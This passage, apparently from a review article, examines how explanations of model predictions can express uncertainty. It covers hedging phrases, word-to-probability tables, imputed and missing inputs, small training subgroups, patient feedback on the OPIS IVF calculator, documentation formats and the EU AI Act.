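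Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They set two confidence thresholds to separate "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", and kept only the responses from the second experiment in which the reader had happened to see the matching phrase. Compared with readers of the ordinary explanations, readers in this subset had confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy and were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

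This is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People using such a system might learn to rely on its wording, or stop noticing it.

A developer who wants to check hedges in free text also needs to know how confident each sentence sounds. To measure this, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) generated answers to the same question at several levels of confidence and had people annotate them. Near-synonyms can sound quite different. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, but on those that began "I'm quite sure it's" 92% of the time. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the true gap could be much smaller.

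### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

A hedge can be in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared the two by having 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some people had no AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the questions. For two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group and in general terms for the other.

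| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with answers that had no hedges. General hedges had smaller, non-significant effects. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results do not show that an AI should write "I". People who saw general hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group. The clearest difference was that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

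Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a right answer was as likely to have one as a wrong answer. Doubting the AI still helped people because it was wrong half the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers. Even with hedges, the AI wasn't worth using here, since people without it did slightly better than any group that had it.

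When a language model explains another model's prediction, "I'm not sure" is also ambiguous. John could not tell whether the uncertainty was about the calculator's 6% or only about the language model's explanation of it. "The calculator's estimate is uncertain" would be clearer.

### Tables, numbers and fine-tuning

When another model has predicted the probability, the language model doesn't need to choose the word for it. Ordinary code can look up the word in a fixed table and require the language model to use it, and a check afterwards can confirm that the word appears in the text. This keeps the words consistent and in order of probability.

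Readers may still not recover the number from the word, as "common" shows, so the developer has to fit the table to how readers interpret the words. Steyvers and colleagues' two thresholds amount to a table with three rows, and their analysis comes closest among these studies to testing such a table on readers. However, they tested answers to quiz questions rather than explanations of predictions.

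Researchers have tested pairing words with numbers more directly. In Budescu and colleagues' international study, printing the ranges beside the IPCC's words helped only modestly. Readers often ignore a guide printed separately, so Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, compared four ways of showing such ranges in a study of 924 people. One format put the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Patients also seem to want numbers, which most people preferred, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed for preferences.

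Fine-tuning, or further training, changes how a language model uses hedges. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe a method by Eikema and colleagues that made a model's hedges better match its own uncertainty. This is most useful for self-explanations, where no other program supplies a probability. However, a better match does not show that readers understand the hedge. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also describe a stricter standard from Band and colleagues, under which a statement of confidence is well calibrated if it lets readers make well-calibrated predictions of their own. A developer could also apply that standard to a table or a printed number by asking readers for their estimates after they read it.

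Uncertainty about the probability itself is harder to put into words with any of these methods. A table would need a cutoff between "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues did not ask readers where it should be. Sivaprasad and Reiter noted in 2024 that researchers had not yet explored how to express a model's overall accuracy together with its confidence in one prediction. For now, a range such as "6%, and probably between 4% and 9%" would at least spare John from guessing what "somewhat" means.

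## 2017 to 2026: telling readers about missing inputs and unsuitable training data

John can see from a range such as "between 4% and 9%" how uncertain his 6% is, but not why. The reason matters because his doctor can remove some causes of uncertainty but can only allow for others. Reiter's data quality challenge covers missing or wrong inputs and unsuitable training data. A third possible fault is that the model has no input for a relevant factor, such as asbestos exposure.

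A program can easily detect a blank field and can sometimes detect that few people in the training data resemble John. It cannot detect the asbestos, because it has no data about asbestos. A developer has to anticipate that gap and write the warning.

### Missing inputs and filled-in values

In *Textually Summarising Incomplete Data*, Inglis, Reiter and Sripada (2017) studied how data journalists describe incomplete data and used what they learned to build NLG algorithms. A pilot evaluation had mixed results and identified several areas for improvement.

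Many prediction models need a value for every input, so developers fill in missing values with estimates, such as the average or the most common value. This is called imputation. In *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models*, Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai (2019) warned that a filled-in value may not match the real situation, and that acting on the resulting explanation can be unsafe. For example, a program might fill in a normal result for a blood test that nobody ordered. A doctor who reads that the patient's normal blood test lowered his risk will see no reason to order the test.

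Suppose that a model gives an adopted man a 12% risk of a disease if a close relative had it and a 5% risk if none did. He does not know which is true. If 10% of people have such a relative, the model can average the two:

0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 5% = 5.7%

This is sound as an estimate for a group. Of 1,000 men in his position, about 100 have an affected relative, and 12 of those will develop the disease. Among the other 900 men, 45 will develop it, which makes 57 in all, or 5.7%. But if the men learned their family histories, the model would not give any of them 5.7%.

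Suppose a program estimates a man's risk of a disease without knowing his family history. It might write only "Your risk is 5.7%," or it might write "Your risk is about 5% if none of your close relatives had the disease and about 12% if one did. We do not know your family history." If doctors offer screening to anyone with a risk above 10%, the first text seems to rule it out. The second shows him that the decision depends on whether a close relative had the disease, which he may be able to find out.

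If screening started at 15% instead, the missing fact could not change the decision, and a warning about it would mostly distract the reader. A developer could therefore have the software mention a missing input only when some plausible value would change what the reader should do. The developer would need to know what decision the reader faces, which is easier for a screening programme with a fixed threshold than for a public website.

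Another advantage of the range is that it stays correct even if people with a blank field differ from everyone else. If 30% of them had an affected relative, the correct average would change to 7.1%, but the two figures in the range would stay the same. But ranges widen quickly as more inputs go missing. Five missing yes-or-no inputs produce 32 possible combinations, and the lowest and highest risks may be too far apart to be useful. The program could then name the input that makes the largest difference, so the doctor knows what to ask first.

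Imputation can also distort the explanation of a prediction. Suppose, for simplicity, that family history is the model's only input, so that its average prediction is 5.7%:

| How the program treats the missing history | Prediction | SHAP value for family history |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes no affected relative | 5.0% | −0.7 points |
| Averages over both possibilities | 5.7% | 0 |
| Assumes an affected relative | 12.0% | +6.3 points |

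Most people have no affected relative, so a program that fills in missing values with the most common one would produce the first row. A language model could then write that the man's risk is below average because the disease does not run in his family, although nobody knows whether it does. An automatic check on rank, sign and value would pass this sentence because it matches the SHAP values.

*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several imputation methods and found that the choice of method can bias SHAP values and so change the explanation. Developers can limit the damage by marking every filled-in value in the table given to the language model and requiring the text to name each of those inputs and say that its value was unknown. Ordinary code can check that the names appear.

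Saeed and Omlin report that Ahmad and colleagues recommended adding disclaimers to such explanations and teaching users about the risks. They want a more measurable approach, based on dimensions of data quality such as completeness, accuracy and consistency. But a general score could still hide an important problem. If the adopted man's record had 19 of 20 inputs, it would be 95% complete, yet the missing input might decide whether he needs screening.

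### Saying which evidence conflicts

Sometimes a record has two values for the same input. A patient might have stopped smoking in 2005 according to one note and smoke a pack a day according to another. His doctor would know what to ask him if a warning cited both notes, but not if it only described the prediction as "somewhat uncertain".

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE that writes such explanations for language models that check claims. The model receives a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE first measures uncertainty from the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ that the model assigns to the three answers:

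uncertainty = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an uncertainty of 0.39. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 give 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10.

CLUE then uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link words, to find pairs of related phrases in the claim and the evidence. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the model receives the three most important pairs and explains how they affect its confidence. In a second version, CLUE also directs the model's attention towards those phrases while it writes the explanation.

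To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input. For three language models on two datasets, they calculated the correlation between the resulting change in uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned the word. With an ordinary prompt that asked for conflicting and supporting passages, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to −0.03. With CLUE, they ranged from 0.005 to 0.102.

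This is an improvement, but the best correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The explanations also mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE supplied.

Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the ordinary prompt and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. Because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, random rankings would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. In the study, one came first 73% of the time for helpfulness, 68% for overall quality and 76% for avoiding redundancy, which was CLUE's best result. The researchers conclude that people consistently preferred CLUE, but the result for overall quality is no evidence of a preference, and the one for helpfulness is weak evidence.

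Naming the conflict remains attractive because it shows the reader what to check. Sun and colleagues did not test whether it helps professional fact-checkers find errors faster. They acknowledge that the method covers only conflicts, but a model may also be uncertain because evidence is missing.

### "Low risk" from 1,519 records and from 19

A complete and correct record does not help much if the model has learned from few people like the patient. Sivaprasad and Reiter illustrate this with the decision tree mentioned earlier, which predicts whether someone will develop heart disease within ten years. Its data are 2,279 records from a health study in Busselton, a town in Western Australia. The tree was right on 92% of the 456 records kept aside for testing.

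One of the decision tree's "low risk" predictions is based on 1,519 records of people outside the two oldest age groups. Another is based on 19 records of people aged 65 to 75 whose cholesterol ratio is not normal and who drink less than 68.5 ml of alcohol a day. Adding "this model is 92% accurate" to both predictions would falsely reassure a patient who received the second one, because the figure is the accuracy of the whole tree, not of the path that led to her prediction.

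The overall accuracy figure can mislead even the first patient. If 8% of people developed heart disease, a model that called everyone low risk would also be right 92% of the time, yet it would miss every case. Sivaprasad and Reiter note that missing a real risk is worse than raising a false alarm, but accuracy counts both errors equally. A patient told "low risk" would learn more from how many people with that prediction later became ill.

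Sivaprasad and Reiter measure confidence in each path with the p-value of a statistical test, where 0 means complete confidence and 1 means none. The larger group, with 1,519 people, gets 0.0 and the smaller one, with 19, gets 0.03, so both look almost certain. The group sizes show the difference better. Even if none of the 19 people had developed heart disease, the true rate among similar people could be as high as about 15%, at the 95% confidence level. With no cases among 1,519 people, it could be at most about 0.2%.

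A program could write "This prediction is based on only 19 people like you." Any patient can understand that sentence, though Sivaprasad and Reiter have not tested their examples on patients or doctors. The count can also overstate how many people resemble the patient. The tree would put a 50-year-old man from Delhi in the group of 1,519 because it uses his age and nothing about where he grew up. His explanation would cite that larger number even though few or none of those people had lived as he did.

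### IVF patients who asked whether the result applied to them

Patients have raised this problem about the Outcome Prediction in Subfertility Tool (OPIS), a public website that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby over six cycles of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Its developers used data on 113,873 women treated by British clinics between 1999 and 2008. IVF has changed since then, and the model has no information on body mass index (BMI) or smoking, both of which affect fertility.

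Sivaprasad and Reiter examined feedback that 44 users left between 2021 and 2023. Of the 37 patients among them, 24% said they did not understand what their results meant. Patients most often asked whether the prediction still applied to them, given a condition that was not among the tool's inputs. The website could not answer this question. In one example, the website gave a 35.04% chance after one cycle and explained that about 35 of 100 couples would have a baby. The two decimal places suggest a precision that data from 1999 to 2008 can hardly support, although other researchers have since checked the model on more recent patients.

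In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) studied the version of OPIS for people who have not yet started treatment. They analysed 62 feedback forms from 2020 to 2024, some of which may come from the same people as the earlier 44. All 14 healthcare professionals said they understood the results, compared with 78% of the 48 patients. Apart from display problems, the patients' written comments were most often about a feature that the tool did not consider.

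One woman with severe endometriosis assumed that her real chance was lower than the calculator's estimate and that she should not rely on it. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict a live birth, and the website did not mention this. Even that explanation may not settle her question if the data did not separate severe cases from mild ones. Another woman was having IVF because her partner was also a woman. The calculator included a question about how long she had been trying to conceive, which did not apply to her. Whatever she entered, the model would compare her with women who had been trying for that long.

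Sivaprasad and colleagues sort such questions into four categories. The last column of the table contains invented examples of how a text might answer each one:

| Why the model does not use the factor | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The developers tested it and it did not matter | Endometriosis | "We checked this, and it did not improve our predictions." |
| Earlier research had found it unimportant | Past use of the contraceptive pill | "Other studies suggest this makes little difference." |
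| It matters, but the data include few such people | A rare condition | "We had data on very few women with this condition, so the estimate is less reliable." |
| The developers had no data on it | Smoking | "We do not know who smoked. The figure is an average that includes smokers." |

A general disclaimer such as "this tool does not consider every factor" would treat all four alike. The woman with endometriosis might then distrust a reasonable estimate, and a heavy smoker might not realise that hers is probably too high. Her 35% is an average over smokers and non-smokers, much as the adopted man's 5.7% was an average over two family histories. His program could calculate a figure for each history, but OPIS has no data from which to calculate hers, so its developers would have to take the size of the effect from other studies.

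The researchers also surveyed people from fertility support groups. They kept 11 of the 13 responses, dropping two from people with no experience of IVF, and interviewed four of the participants. The participants looked at the prediction for a fictional patient, rated their understanding and trust, and answered questions about the patient's graph. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated their understanding at 0.86 on average but scored 0.76 on the questions.

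People who felt they understood more also trusted the tool more, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between felt and tested understanding was −0.4, which could easily be due to chance in such a small group. Eight of the 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate, so other patients might find the graph harder. The questions covered only how to read the graph, so a patient could answer them all correctly and still not know that the data were old or that smoking was missing.

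Only one participant brought up the model's accuracy unprompted, but when the researchers offered a list of questions, eight of the 11 chose one about the model's performance or data. Patients may express a doubt about the training data as a question about their own condition because they know more about their condition than about the data. Sivaprasad and colleagues propose a dialogue system in which patients can name their condition and get a specific answer. The answers would be based on checked sources so that a language model does not make them up. They were still developing the system in 2025.

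### What users ask about training data

The list in that survey came from Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*. They interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what users want to know, and compiled a bank of typical questions. On data, users wanted to know the limitations above all, and asked about the sample size, possible biases, whether the sample covered critical subgroups, and what was missing.

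The designers said these questions came up mostly when people started using a product, and less often in day-to-day work. A doctor who uses a system every day may therefore need a description of its training data only once, but a warning whenever an input is missing. A patient who visits a website once needs both during that visit.

Liao and colleagues interviewed designers rather than users, so their evidence is second-hand, and many of the products were for professionals. This may be why their question bank had no category for the IVF patients' most common question. Sivaprasad and colleagues added one, called "Feature why not considered".

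In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) wrote explanations that describe a system's training data to its users. After studying what people wanted to know, they showed the explanations to participants in four scenarios. The results suggest that such explanations can change how trustworthy people consider a system and help them judge whether it is fair. The study does not show that people relied on the systems more appropriately.

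### Documentation and legal duties

Developers already have standard formats for recording this information. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed datasheets that explain who collected a dataset and how, what it contains, what is missing and which uses it suits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people.

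A datasheet for OPIS could answer most of the patients' questions about endometriosis, smoking and the age of the data. But few patients would look for it, and it would describe the data in general rather than the reader's case. It is more useful as a source for a program, or the person who designs its templates, to take the one sentence that applies to a patient.

The European Union's AI Act also deals mainly with information for organisations. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to give organisations that use it instructions covering its accuracy and limitations. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups, the input data it needs and relevant information about its training data. A hospital using such a system would receive these instructions, but Article 13 does not require it to pass them on to patients.

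Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention missing inputs or training data. A rejected loan applicant could reasonably argue that a guessed income was a main element of the decision, but a bank might disagree. Article 86 would probably not help the users of a tool like OPIS, because someone who reads an estimate on a website at home has received no decision from an organisation.

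Article 13 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment's effect on Article 86 is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, but it depends on that chapter's rules for what counts as high-risk.

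### Whether readers take in a stated limit

Warnings help only if readers notice them and draw the right conclusion. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied the related problem of whether readers recognise what they cannot learn from an explanation. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three kinds of explanation and answered questions about them, including some that the explanation did not cover.

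The participants rarely said that information was missing and instead made assumptions, apparently without noticing. For example, four of the nine saw from feature attributions that an input had lowered the score and concluded that they could tell how changing that input would affect the score, which attributions do not show.

All nine also looked at curves showing how the score would change with each input, and assumed that the steepest curve belonged to the most important input. Showing them all three explanations together did not reliably correct such mistakes, even though the right answers were on the screen. Some participants used the additional explanations to confirm what they already believed. Documents like model cards may fail in the same way, because they also rely on readers to find the relevant information and notice that it contradicts what they believe.

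Xuan and colleagues then tested a remedy with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or curves. One group received only the explanation, with a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation lacked the information needed for an answer and why. For a third group, the chatbot, called Explanation Navigator, also supplied another explanation that contained the answer. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

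| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limit | Chatbot states the limit and fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attributions, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limit helped, but supplying the missing information helped much more. People who had heard "cannot tell" many times did better on the answerable questions about attributions, which suggests they had not just learned to choose that answer. But the groups with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of their gain may come from practice.

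The chatbot responded to each person's own question, whereas everyone in the first group got the same note. A standard disclaimer about data may therefore work less well than a sentence about the reader's own missing test. The results also support using the longer text for the adopted man, which names the unknown fact and gives the risk for each possibility.

However, the experiment concerned the limits of explanations, not of data, and it measured comprehension rather than decisions. The closest evidence on decisions is Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which people did not ignore "I'm not sure". But the hedges were placed at random, so the researchers could not test whether people responded more strongly when a warning was justified.

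A test of data warnings could use cases like the adopted man's. Doctors would decide whether to offer screening, using a threshold of 10% risk, and could ask for any missing fact first. The missing fact could move the risk across the threshold in only half of the cases. A good warning would lead doctors to ask for the fact in those cases without making them ask more often in the others. Researchers would also have to repeat the test after several weeks of use, because a doctor who has seen the same warning for hundreds of patients may no longer read it.
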